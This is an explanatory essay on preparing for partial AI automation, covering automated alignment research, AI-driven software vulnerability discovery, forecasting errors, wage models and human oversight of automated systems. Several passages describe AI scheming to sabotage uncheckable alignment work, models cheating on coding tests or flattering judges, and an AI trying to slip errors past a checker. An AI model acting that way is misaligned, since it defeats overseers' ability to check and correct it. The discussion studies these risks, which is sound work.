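Efforts to automate protective tasks first may not achieve much. Companies may already be building the most useful tools, and the next generation of AI may make today's work obsolete. Speeding up one use of AI could also speed up AI in general. In the *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Forethought considers this risk very small for something like a negotiation tool, but accepts that automating research in one field may help to automate it in others. This concern applies to the protective task that people discuss most, because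 it is a kind of AI research.

### Alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of this work. If AI speeds up the rest of AI research while alignment still depends on human researchers, who are slow and scarce, they probably won't finish in time.

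Carlsmith's goal is an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He argues that this is no harder to build than a safe superintelligence, because a safe superintelligence would itself be such an AI. The alignment researcher is probably much easier to build, and it could then help with the remaining work.

To automate a task reliably, you have to be able to tell whether the AI did it well. Otherwise the AI may learn to flatter its judges or cheat on their tests, or it may produce work nobody can evaluate. Carlsmith therefore sorts research by how people judge it. They can judge some research by whether a number went up, such as a model's score at predicting text. No single number is enough to judge most science, but people can check ideas with experiments and proofs, and experts tend to agree eventually.

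People can't check other work with experiments or proofs, so they can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith calls this conceptual research, and his examples are philosophy, speculation about the future and some political debates, where disagreements often last for generations. The name refers to how people judge the work. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual leap, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions.

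Alignment research includes both testable and conceptual work. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. Conceptual questions include what an "agent" is and what could go wrong with a kind of AI that nobody has built.

Carlsmith would automate the experimental part first, because people are better at judging it and because it could show them how to judge the conceptual part. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. They could then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce those results with the model's help, using methods such as having two AIs argue opposite sides. If the physicists succeed, the method may help people judge other work beyond their own expertise. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see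 which methods help people find them. Or they could train a model on easy problems, check how it does on harder ones, and use the result to predict how it will do on problems too hard to check. Automated researchers could run thousands of such experiments.

The last method fails if the AI is scheming, meaning that it secretly works against the people in charge to gain power. Such an AI could sabotage its work on problems that people can't check while doing honest work on the rest. Carlsmith thinks using schemers for alignment research should scare us. If it came to that, he would trust the experimental work more, because people can check the results without trusting whoever produced them.

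He also admits that experiments won't be enough in the end, because he expects a safe superintelligence to require conceptual advances. But he is cautiously optimistic that the first automated alignment researchers won't need major ones. Even then, someone has to combine the experimental evidence into an argument that the system is safe to use, which is partly conceptual work.

### Would capabilities research come first anyway?

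The features that make experimental alignment research a good candidate for early automation are at least as common in capabilities research, the work of making AI more capable. Capabilities researchers have plenty of metrics to improve, so a company that automates whatever is easiest to check may speed up the dangerous work first.

Carlsmith replies that capabilities research is less clear-cut than this suggests, because its researchers also have to choose experiments and interpret results, and AI models already cheat on the kind of coding tasks these researchers would want to hand over. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to learn how to judge AI's work, and alignment researchers can use what the companies learn. Alignment experiments also run at computer speed, with direct access to the model's internals, and often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments.

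He doesn't think this settles the matter. If an AI cheats in capabilities research, the company may lose a training run and try again, but there may be no second try if the AI cheats in an argument that a powerful system is safe. Companies might also solve the problem late, by training models on tasks with clear scores until the models become good at everything. By then, the models might be capable enough to scheme.

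If Carlsmith is right, experimental alignment research could be automated at about the same time as capabilities research. His reply gives little reason to expect it sooner, and conceptual alignment research would probably be automated later. Keeping alignment research ahead would then depend on how much computing power and staff companies give it, and on whether they are willing to slow capabilities research. Carlsmith considers extra time extremely valuable even if alignment research is successfully automated.

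### Five properties of a research task

David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, gives a more detailed way to predict the order. He argues that five properties determine how quickly AI automates a research task:

- how cheaply someone can check the result
- how clearly someone has specified the task
- how quickly feedback arrives
- how much training data exists for that kind of work
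- how many fields the task draws on

Running a standard test on a new model does well on all five. Deciding whether to worry more about AI that manipulates people or AI that helps to make weapons does badly on all five. Africa finds that the properties tend to go together, which lets him sort alignment research into four categories:

| Category | Example | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
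| Carrying out a specified plan | Run a known test on a new model | Nearly all automated within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended work within one field | Design a test for flattery | Possible by mid-2027 if recent trends continue |
| Turning a vague worry into a precise question | Define deception well enough to test for it | About twice as fast with AI's help, but no great change within 18 months |
| Deciding what matters | Choose a research agenda | Probably last |

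He expected well-specified mathematical work to lag behind experimental AI research by 6 to 12 months, but that guess now looks wrong because AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis by November. His first property may explain the error, since Lean can check a proof with almost no effort.

Africa thinks alignment researchers are mainly short of good questions. In three of its five research agendas, his team states that it has not yet found the right precise questions. This shortage limits what Carlsmith's first step can achieve by itself. Even if experiments were instant, people would still have to frame the questions, and Africa expects AI only to halve the time that takes.

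But the two agree about what would help most. Africa writes that new ways to check claims about alignment, such as a tool that turns a proposed definition into testable predictions, would do more than anything else to speed up the two slowest categories. Carlsmith wants automated researchers to begin with much the same thing. Better checking methods would also help capabilities researchers, so having them wouldn't guarantee that safety stays ahead. But without them, the conceptual half of alignment research may hardly speed up.

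### Finding software flaws before fixing them

Software security provides figures on what happens when AI takes over one half of a protective job before the other. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also scans open-source software and publishes a ledger of the results.

By November, that ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, the programmers who look after each project. The count comes from the security company VulnCheck, whose criticisms Poireault (2026) describes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. It is probably too gloomy. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's own dashboard shows 629 flaws with a published fix, because it includes cases where the maintainers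 never answered the report. That is about 12% of the reported flaws, compared with 4% by VulnCheck's count. (VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and its article ends with an advertisement.)

Most of the AI's findings had not reached a maintainer. The dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) puts the number reviewed by late August at 5,008, so from then on reviewers got through about 20 a day. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the total grew by 11,813 between 8 September and 2 November, or more than 200 a day. At 20 reviews a day, the existing backlog alone would take over four years to clear.

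In October Anthropic began letting open-source projects ask for vulnerability reports that nobody has reviewed, instead of waiting for validated ones. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company did not have enough people to validate what its models found. Cornelißen puts the number of reports sent at nearly 5,000. Maintainers must then check the reports themselves. VulnCheck reports that of 34 published reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity, while nine were still pending.

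### Why the order matters

A flaw that nobody has found does no harm. Once AI can find it, the users' safety depends on whether the maintainers fix it before an attacker finds it too. Suppose a program has 200 hidden flaws. Without AI, its maintainers don't find them, and attackers have a 0.1% chance each month of finding any particular one. With AI, the maintainers find all 200 immediately, while attackers' chance rises to 2% a month. (All of these numbers are invented.)

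| Who has the AI | Fixes per month | Flaws attackers find in 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 4 |
| Attackers only | 0 | 66 |
| Both | 10 | 37 |
| Maintainers, then attackers ten months later | 10 | 12 |
| Both | 100 | 6 |
| Maintainers, then attackers ten months later | 100 | 0.3 |

When both sides have the AI and the maintainers can fix only ten flaws a month, attackers spend about 19 months finding flaws faster than they did before AI. After that, the program is safer than ever because none of the 200 flaws remains. The maintainers are still right to use the AI, since attackers would find 66 flaws if only they had it. The danger arises when the ability to find flaws spreads before the ability to fix them.

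Reporting a flaw can add to the danger, because someone may leak the report, and a published fix shows attackers where to look on computers whose owners haven't installed it. Researchers also usually set a deadline, after which they publish the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces a cut in its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, so it doesn't stay secret for as long. But a shorter deadline helps only if maintainers can meet it. In the example, those who fix ten flaws a month would have 190 left after 30 days.

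There is some evidence that others find the same flaws. VulnCheck reports that the ledger listed two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November, and takes this as a sign that people are finding flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Record-keeping may also explain part of such a sudden jump. There is much less evidence of harm so far. VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Attacks can go unnoticed, and the catalogue omits flaws that are still secret, but these figures don't show that users are already worse off.

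### What would close the gap

Companies that fix their own code have done much better. Anthropic reported in May that a Palo Alto Networks release had included more than five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). These companies can assign paid staff who know the code. So part of the gap in open-source software comes from a shortage of people, which money could reduce without new technology.

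AI can also do more of the fixing. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes reports that arrive with a proposed fix. A maintainer still has to check that the fix works and breaks nothing else, so proposed fixes help most in projects with good automated tests.

Checking reports before sending them helps too. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that verifies every flaw and sends maintainers evidence they can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He has an obvious stake in the comparison, and 120 reports are far easier to handle than 5,000. Still, the result suggests that maintainers respond well to reports they can trust.

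A different approach is to remove code that attackers can reach and users don't need. This gets rid of the flaws in that code, including those nobody has found. In *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, Constantin (2026) reports on an attempt to do this in 25 open-source projects and quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, who calls the approach "the one thing that reliably works".

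A safer order would have been to automate checking reports and fixes first, then fixing flaws, and only then searching for them at scale. Nobody could impose that order, because a model that is good at reading and writing code can already search for flaws. But a company that trains such a model can decide when to release it, and can give maintainers the model and the staff to use it before attackers have anything similar.

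### Forecasts, facts and negotiations

Forethought's other tools would protect people less directly. Good forecasts of new technology would give governments more time to prepare, and reliable fact-checking would help people know whom to trust. Automated negotiators could search through far more possible agreements than diplomats have time to consider, perhaps including one that lets rival AI companies slow down together. Forethought argues for these ideas but doesn't report any trials of them.

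Forecasting looks the easiest of the three to automate well, because developers can test it on past events. Carlsmith suggests giving a model only information from before a certain date and scoring its predictions about what happened next. The scores would be a weaker guide to how well the model predicts events with no close precedent, which matter most here. Fact-checkers can also test their tools on claims they have already checked, though many public arguments depend on claims that nobody has settled.

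Negotiation is harder to score, since nobody knows what the best available agreement was. Automating it can also do harm even when the automation works. Forethought warns that better coordination tools could help a small group take and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to make credible threats.

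## Why might partial automation be easier to prepare for, and does the argument hold?

Machines have taken over human tasks one at a time for about 250 years, and most people are better off as a result. *Our Servants Will Do That For Us* (Borretti, 2026) attributes this to the fact that engineers could automate only work simple enough to reduce to a procedure. That work was mostly drudgery, and people moved on to work that was usually more interesting. Borretti expects AI that can do every kind of work to break this pattern, because it would take over the interesting work along with the drudgery.

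People therefore have long experience of partial automation and none of total automation. The claim that they can also prepare for partial automation more easily depends on five premises:

- It gives warning, because people see machines do some jobs before they can do the rest.
- It leaves time to act on the warning.
- Most people keep earning wages, so taxes, unemployment insurance and training still work.
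- People still work alongside the machines and can catch their mistakes.
- Machines that do only some tasks can do fewer kinds of harm, so they need fewer safeguards.

History supports these premises for automation that was slow and covered a few tasks at a time. But AI may take over many tasks within a few years, including some that speed up the automation of the rest.

### Did forecasters see recent progress coming?

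Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had underestimated AI progress. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly.

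| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
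| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (AI researchers) | OpenAI published a computer-checked proof in September 2026 |

The 2054 estimate was the median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Even Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most people, gave this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

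Forecasts for a single year have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts for 2025 with the results. The forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the best score was 40.7%. They were about right on a test of AI research skills and 12.6 points too low on a test of simple computer use. Their largest error was on Cybench, a hacking test, where they were 20 points too low. One test is weak evidence, but people particularly need advance warning of AI's hacking ability.

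Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two mistakes. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old and new trends. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% on a difficult test looks trivial, but it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts then improved. This supports the premise, since he could learn from his errors only because AI was improving in stages he could watch.

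Most forecasters also expected GDP and employment to have hardly changed by now, and they were right. Tests of AI have therefore given much more warning than economic statistics. A finance ministry that watched only growth and unemployment would have noticed nothing unusual in the nine months when AI's best score on FrontierMath rose from about 40% to 94%.

### How much time is there?

In April and May 2026, a panel of experts and superforecasters estimated when a commercial AI system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a person would cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before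 2100, that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Total automation would come later, because the milestone leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people.

On these figures, governments have more than twenty years to prepare. But the experts also see a roughly 20% chance of reaching the milestone by 2039, or 25% assuming it is eventually reached. Someone who starts medical school in 2026 may have only a few years of specialist practice before 2039.

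The forecast dates may also be too late. The panel answered before AI's main mathematical results of 2026, and both groups have recently underestimated progress. The experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed.

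Automating a high-leverage task could shorten the time further. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from a group that forecasts AI progress, tracks a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. Suppose the experts' 2050 date assumes today's pace throughout, and that AI research becomes automated in 2030. If the pace then doubles, the remaining 20 years of progress take ten, and what the experts expected in 2050 arrives in 2040. If the pace quadruples, it arrives in 2035. Some of the experts probably allowed for a speed-up already, so this arithmetic may count it twice. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes significant disagreement about whether automating AI research would transform the economy.

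Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation is more reassuring. Princeton's finance centre, summarising their February talk, says weak links could delay explosive growth by 75 years, which may give humanity time to deal with inequality, politics and the dangers of AI (Princeton BCF, 2026). But the simulation assumes that machines improve only as fast as they have in the past. Even if it is right, it describes the growth of the whole economy, and translators could lose their work, or terrorists could gain a weapon, decades before that growth explodes.

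The time available to prepare also depends on when people start. A firm that waits until automation visibly changes its industry may have little time left, because adoption can jump even when AI improves steadily.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

Most countries' safety nets are designed for economies where most adults earn wages. Workers pay taxes and insurance contributions, and training helps people who lose one job find another. Partial automation seems to leave all of this in place.

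Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what happens to wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. They combine tasks much as Jones and Tonetti do, with σ below 1, and assume that machines and people are equally productive at any task that machines can do. Let K be the amount of work that all the machines can do and L the amount that all the people can do. A unit of human work earns more than a unit of machine work as long as

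```
share of tasks automated < K / (K + L)
```

Suppose the machines can do ten times as much work as the people and σ is 0.2. Korinek and Suh's formulas then give these results, with output and wages both set to 1 before any automation:

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
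| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

At first, wages rise because machines are plentiful and the tasks left to people limit output. Later, the same number of workers crowd into so few tasks that human work is no longer scarce. Once 91% of tasks are automated, the remaining tasks can't occupy everyone, so some people have to compete directly with machines and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns.

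Wages peak when machines do about 82% of tasks, then fall by 85% by the time the share reaches 91%, so the whole fall happens while automation is still partial. A government that took rising wages as a sign of safety would see no reason to worry until machines did four fifths of all tasks. Its safety net would then quickly lose its funding, because between 80% and 90% automation the wages available to tax fall by three quarters, even as output grows by half.

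In practice people would keep building machines during the transition, which supports wages because more machines make human work scarcer. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it, with σ at 0.5:

| Scenario | Tasks automated | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise indefinitely |
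| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks very quickly, the rest slowly | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the aggressive scenario, machines do about 84% of tasks when wages collapse. The burst-of-automation scenario more closely matches AI that takes over office work but leaves many harder tasks to people. Automation never becomes total in that scenario, but workers still go through several years of very low wages.

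The recovery helps explain why other models predict that the last human tasks will pay extremely well. If machines do 90% of tasks, human work is scarce only when the machines can do more than nine times as much work as the people. If machines do 97%, they must be able to do more than 32 times as much. An economy that keeps building machines will eventually pass either figure, but people will still need an income until then.

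The effect on wages also depends on which tasks machines take over. When Korinek and Suh add a research sector to the model, automating research raises the return to all inputs, including labour, and wages can recover even after a collapse. Scarce land or minerals have the opposite effect. If a tenth of income goes to resources in fixed supply, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario.

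The model assumes that anyone can do any remaining task and that everyone finds work at some wage. In a real economy, much of the fall in wages might instead take the form of unemployment, and it would reach some people long before others. Korinek and Suh also consider workers with different skills. Each worker loses their advantage once machines can do the most complex task that worker can do. A shrinking group at the top then earns more and more while everyone else's pay falls to the machine's level. People who have invested the most in their skills could lose the most when machines overtake them.

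Early figures show losses concentrated among young workers. In *AI links, 8/21/2026* (Kling, 2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen write that they see no widespread job displacement due to AI. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Other differences between the occupations could account for part of the gap.

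The argument therefore holds for wages when automation is slow or covers a small part of the economy. Unemployment insurance works well in those conditions because it collects from many people to pay a few. Training is less certain to help even then, because a two-year course is a poor investment if machines take over the new job in the third year. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) cites the stark differences between the scenarios as a reason for adaptable policy.

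### Can people still catch the machines' mistakes?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned this premise in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the people who supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the remaining tasks, which are often the hardest. They also expect the operator to take over when the machine fails, but someone who rarely does the work by hand gradually forgets how. People are also bad at watching for rare faults. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

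The crash of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009 fits this description. Autor and Manyika (2025) recount it in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, drawing on a book by the engineer and historian David Mindell. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, a fairly routine fault, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots had little recent practice at flying by hand, and they faced at least nineteen warning and caution messages. They let the plane stall and never recovered, although lowering the nose and keeping the wings level would have saved it.

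Doctors may lose skills too. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced such a system and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

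Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, said the result surprised him and suggested that overreliance on AI was partly responsible. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*, the researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection. This caution is justified because the study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods. Once the centres had AI, for example, doctors may have used it for the patients they were most worried about, which would leave fewer adenomas to find in the others. The difference persisted, however, after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

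The same doctors may still do better overall with AI than without it. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, finds that in many randomised trials doctors detected more growths with the AI on, though the extra ones were mostly very small. It is still unclear whether detecting them prevents deaths from cancer. Results also vary a lot between trials. *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* reports a randomised trial with no significant improvement, in which experienced doctors found adenomas in 43% of patients without AI and 44% with it. It also cites an Italian trial in which the rate rose from 40% to 54%.

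Suppose a hospital's adenoma detection rate rose by 14 percentage points when the AI was on, as in the Italian trial, and fell by 6 points when it was off, as in the Polish study. Its doctors would find adenomas in more patients overall as long as they used AI in over 30% of examinations. The loss of skill would matter mainly when the system failed or a patient had something the AI had not been trained to recognise, which are the cases where a hospital relies on people as a backup.

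AI may also help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later examinations than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so it can show little more than that a loss of skill isn't inevitable.

A person who has kept all their skills can still fail as a check on a machine if they don't know when to overrule it. Autor and Manyika describe an experiment in which radiologists used CheXpert, an AI tool that reads chest X-rays. The tool alone did better than two thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not, on average, improve their performance. They often overruled the tool when it was confident and gave up their own better judgement when it was unsure.

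Other combinations have worked well. Autor and Manyika also cite a study of 2,133 difficult medical cases that compared doctors alone, five AI models alone, and the two combined. The combination was right on about 85% more cases than doctors alone and 15% to 20% more than AI alone. These figures imply that the AI models were right more than one and a half times as often as the doctors, but the doctors still improved the result because they made different mistakes. As AI improves, people will add less unless they keep catching things it misses.

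Autor and Manyika think the solution is to build different tools. They distinguish automation tools, such as an automatic gearbox, which do a job without supervision, from collaboration tools, such as a stethoscope, which are useful only to someone with the relevant skill. A machine that tries to automate a whole task and doesn't quite succeed makes a poor collaborator, because it lets people's skills decline and then suddenly needs them. Their example of a better design is the head-up display, which shows the plane's direction and speed in the pilot's line of sight while the pilot flies. Airlines have found that planes suffer fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with this display than when they use automatic landing. In medicine, Google's AMIE, a research prototype, asks questions when it is unsure and explains its reasoning so that a doctor can challenge it. (Manyika works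 for Google.)

This is good advice where mistakes are dangerous and AI can't yet do the whole job. It is harder to follow where firms use AI to save labour. A collaboration tool takes up an expert's time by design, while a firm that gives AI a long chain of tasks saves money by having the expert review the work only at the end. Airlines have a strong reason to keep their pilots in practice because crashes are public and expensive, but a company whose AI writes slightly wrong market reports has much less reason to do the same for its analysts.

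Losing skilled human checkers may also matter less than it seems if the AI comes to make far fewer mistakes. In an invented example, an AI system errs in 5% of cases and a practised checker catches 90% of those errors, leaving uncaught errors in 0.5% of cases. Later the AI errs in only 0.1% of cases, and the checker, now bored and out of practice, catches 30% of the errors. That leaves uncaught errors in 0.07% of cases, about a seventh as many, so the work is much safer despite the worse checking. The exception is an AI whose remaining errors are far more harmful than its earlier ones, or one that is trying to get something past the checker.

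### Harm needs only one broken link

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that the large gains from AI have to wait until machines can do the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit total output. As evidence, Jones points out that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they did in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. Harm can come sooner, because breaking one link can do a lot of damage. For example, someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

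For an economy with twenty equally important tasks and a σ of one half, the production function implies that unlimited amounts of one task would raise output by only 5%. But if an attack cut that task to a tenth of its usual level, output would fall by 31%, and a cut to a hundredth would reduce output by 83%. These losses assume that nobody has time to find a substitute, so they are more realistic for a week without electronic payments than for a year without them.

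A partly automated economy can thus face some of the worst risks of AI before it gets most of the benefits. In his May 2026 slides, Jones gives Anthropic's Mythos and the automation of software engineering as an example of harm that can come quickly. The unfixed software flaws that Mythos has helped to find would be just as dangerous even if AI were useless at accounting, medicine and law.

Jones also estimates how much it would be worth spending on protection. US policy typically values preventing one death at about $10 million, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person. If the 1% risk is spread over twenty years, this comes to about 5% of GDP a year. This calculation ignores how much the spending would reduce the risk, and the amount Jones considers easy to justify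 is much lower, at a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year. Neither figure depends on total automation, because the same reasoning applies as soon as one kind of AI can cause a catastrophe.

Some safeguards are only needed for very broad AI, but the number of tasks a machine can do is a poor guide to how many safeguards it needs. Jones's slides quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. A company using software that only does payroll doesn't face that problem and can protect itself with ordinary audits and backups. But a narrow AI that can design viruses needs nearly all the protection against misuse that a general one would, including screening of DNA orders, secure storage of the model and checks on who is using it.

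### Would total automation be politically simpler?

One objection to the whole argument is that partial automation divides people. If machines take over the work of translators, most voters lose nothing and get cheaper translations. Borretti observes that people tend to find their own work meaningful and to care only about the results of everyone else's. He writes that if everyone on Earth listed the jobs they would like machines to do, the combined list would include every job. A government that automates tasks one group at a time may therefore never face a majority that wants to compensate the people who lose.

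Under total automation, nearly all workers would lose their jobs at about the same time. They would have a common interest in a new way of sharing income, and retraining would not be an alternative. The pandemic is a rough parallel. When lockdowns stopped millions of people from working in early 2020, many rich countries set up wage support within weeks, which they had seldom done for workers in a single declining industry.

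Full automation would also leave more to share. Jones points out that if AI changes everything, GDP would be enormous, and that rich countries already redistribute a lot. In the example with ten times as much machine work as human work, output after full automation is 11, of which the machines' owners receive 10 and workers receive 1. Restoring wages to their peak of 6.8 would take 58% of the owners' income. If the owners' income then grew by 18% a year, the long-run growth rate in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, the share needed would fall to 30% after four years, provided the tax didn't slow growth.

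However, people with a common interest may still lack the power to act on it. Workers have won concessions partly because employers needed their labor, which they could withhold by striking, and governments needed the taxes on their wages, which make up much of their revenue. People whose work nobody needs would have neither kind of leverage, and they would be asking for more than half the income of the machines' owners. In a democracy they could still vote, but they would depend on the owners obeying the law.

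Compensating the losers from partial automation costs much less than compensating those from total automation. If 5% of workers lose their jobs, replacing all of their wages costs the other 95% about 5% of their pay. So partial automation is easier to handle financially but possibly harder politically. No country can avoid the political problem by waiting for total automation, because partial automation comes first. If the owners of AI companies grow rich and influential during partial automation while the losers remain a minority, the rules in force when automation becomes total may favor the owners.

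### Which kinds of partial automation fit the argument

The five premises hold for some sets of tasks and fail for others:

| What machines take over | Warning | Time | Wages continue | People catch mistakes | Few safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One office task at a time, such as payroll | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, where checking is cheap | Yes |
| Proof-checking and type-checking by fixed rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely needed | Yes |
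| Most office work within a few years | From tests, hardly from wages | Little | Possibly not | Less and less | No |
| AI research | Mostly inside AI companies | Little, if progress speeds up | Yes, at first | Only for work that people can judge | No |
| Finding software flaws | Some, though forecasts were too low | Little | Yes | Yes, but too slowly | No |

The argument works well for familiar automation, which is slow and narrow and has checkable results, but poorly for high-leverage tasks. Automating a task that speeds up the automation of other tasks takes away the time to prepare that partial automation was supposed to provide, and if a task can break an essential link, automating it creates the danger before automation has produced most of its wealth.

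Even for those tasks, total automation could be harder to prepare for. Machines that can do everything can also hack banks, design viruses and speed up AI research, and people may have no wages to fall back on. Human checking is the clearest exception. A system that runs itself until an emergency and then hands control to someone out of practice can be more dangerous than either a skilled person or a machine that never needs help.

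## What does preparing for partial automation involve?

Preparation has two largely separate parts. One is helping workers whose paid tasks are automated. The other is monitoring tasks, such as AI research, whose automation could leave everyone else no time to prepare. Governments have decades of experience helping laid-off workers but hardly any monitoring AI laboratories.

### The labour market in late 2026

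US unemployment fell from 4.1% in October 2026 to 4.0% in November. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the rate fell because people stopped working or looking for work. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, though analysts had expected a gain of 90,000. The labour force shrank by 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. If all of that million people still wanted jobs, the rate would be about 4.6%, but ageing and lower immigration also shrink a labour force. One economist Rainey quotes took the same figures as a sign of full employment.

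Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in a country where employers typically lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. As Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, the count includes only announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include layoffs that had other causes, since a company may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. A separate count of such layoffs by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable over those five months, so these counts partly reflect what companies choose to announce.

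Layoffs from automation may also come late. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, low layoffs in a growing economy are weak evidence that layoffs will stay low in the next recession.

The clearest signs of trouble are among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, trace the 19% employment gap for 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations mainly to firms hiring fewer of them. The decline is concentrated where AI mostly replaces human tasks, while employment is flat or rising where it mostly helps people with their work. They call their findings descriptive, not causal, because the gap narrows once they account for education, partly predates generative AI, and is larger in their payroll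 data than in national surveys.

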